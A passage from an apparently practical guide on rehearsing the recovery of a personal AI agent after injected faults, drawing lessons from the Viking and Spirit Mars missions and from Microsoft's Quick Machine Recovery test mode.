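2. Introduce one fault, such as an invalid setting, a damaged memory database, a revoked model key or a wrong digit in the owner's phone number.
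3. Start a clock and ask someone to recover the agent using only the written instructions and the keys stored outside it.
4. Stop the clock when the agent completes a known task that the owner has sent through the usual chat service.

It helps to record separately how long the person took to notice the fault, find its cause and restore the agent. If finding the cause took 50 minutes and restoring a copy took three, better logs will save more time than faster disks. Some drills should rule out easy remedies, for example by disconnecting the network or making every saved version unusable. Microsoft provides a test mode and a test package for Quick Machine Recovery so that administrators can rehearse a repair.

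The evidence that rehearsed plans work better comes from individual cases, not controlled comparisons. Viking's engineers discovered during the emergency that they couldn't send long command sequences quickly enough. A drill would have revealed this while the lander still worked, although nobody can say whether faster commands would have saved it.

Spirit's team ran extensive tests before the landing, including full rehearsals of operations, but never saw the restart loop. The test systems held fewer files than the real rover, and the rehearsals were too short for files to build up. Data from one rehearsal did show free memory shrinking, but nobody analysed it until after the failure. An agent's recovery drills should therefore use a copy of the memory it has built up over months, and someone should check whether RAM or disk use keeps rising.

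Once the loop had begun, the engineers tried their commands on test equipment on Earth before sending them to Mars. In a real failure, an operator with a spare machine can likewise copy the broken agent to it and test a repair on the copy first.

One successful drill is weak evidence that a repair will work, so it is better to vary the fault and the person carrying out the repair from one drill to the next, and to repeat a drill after any change to the supervisor, the backups or the login details.
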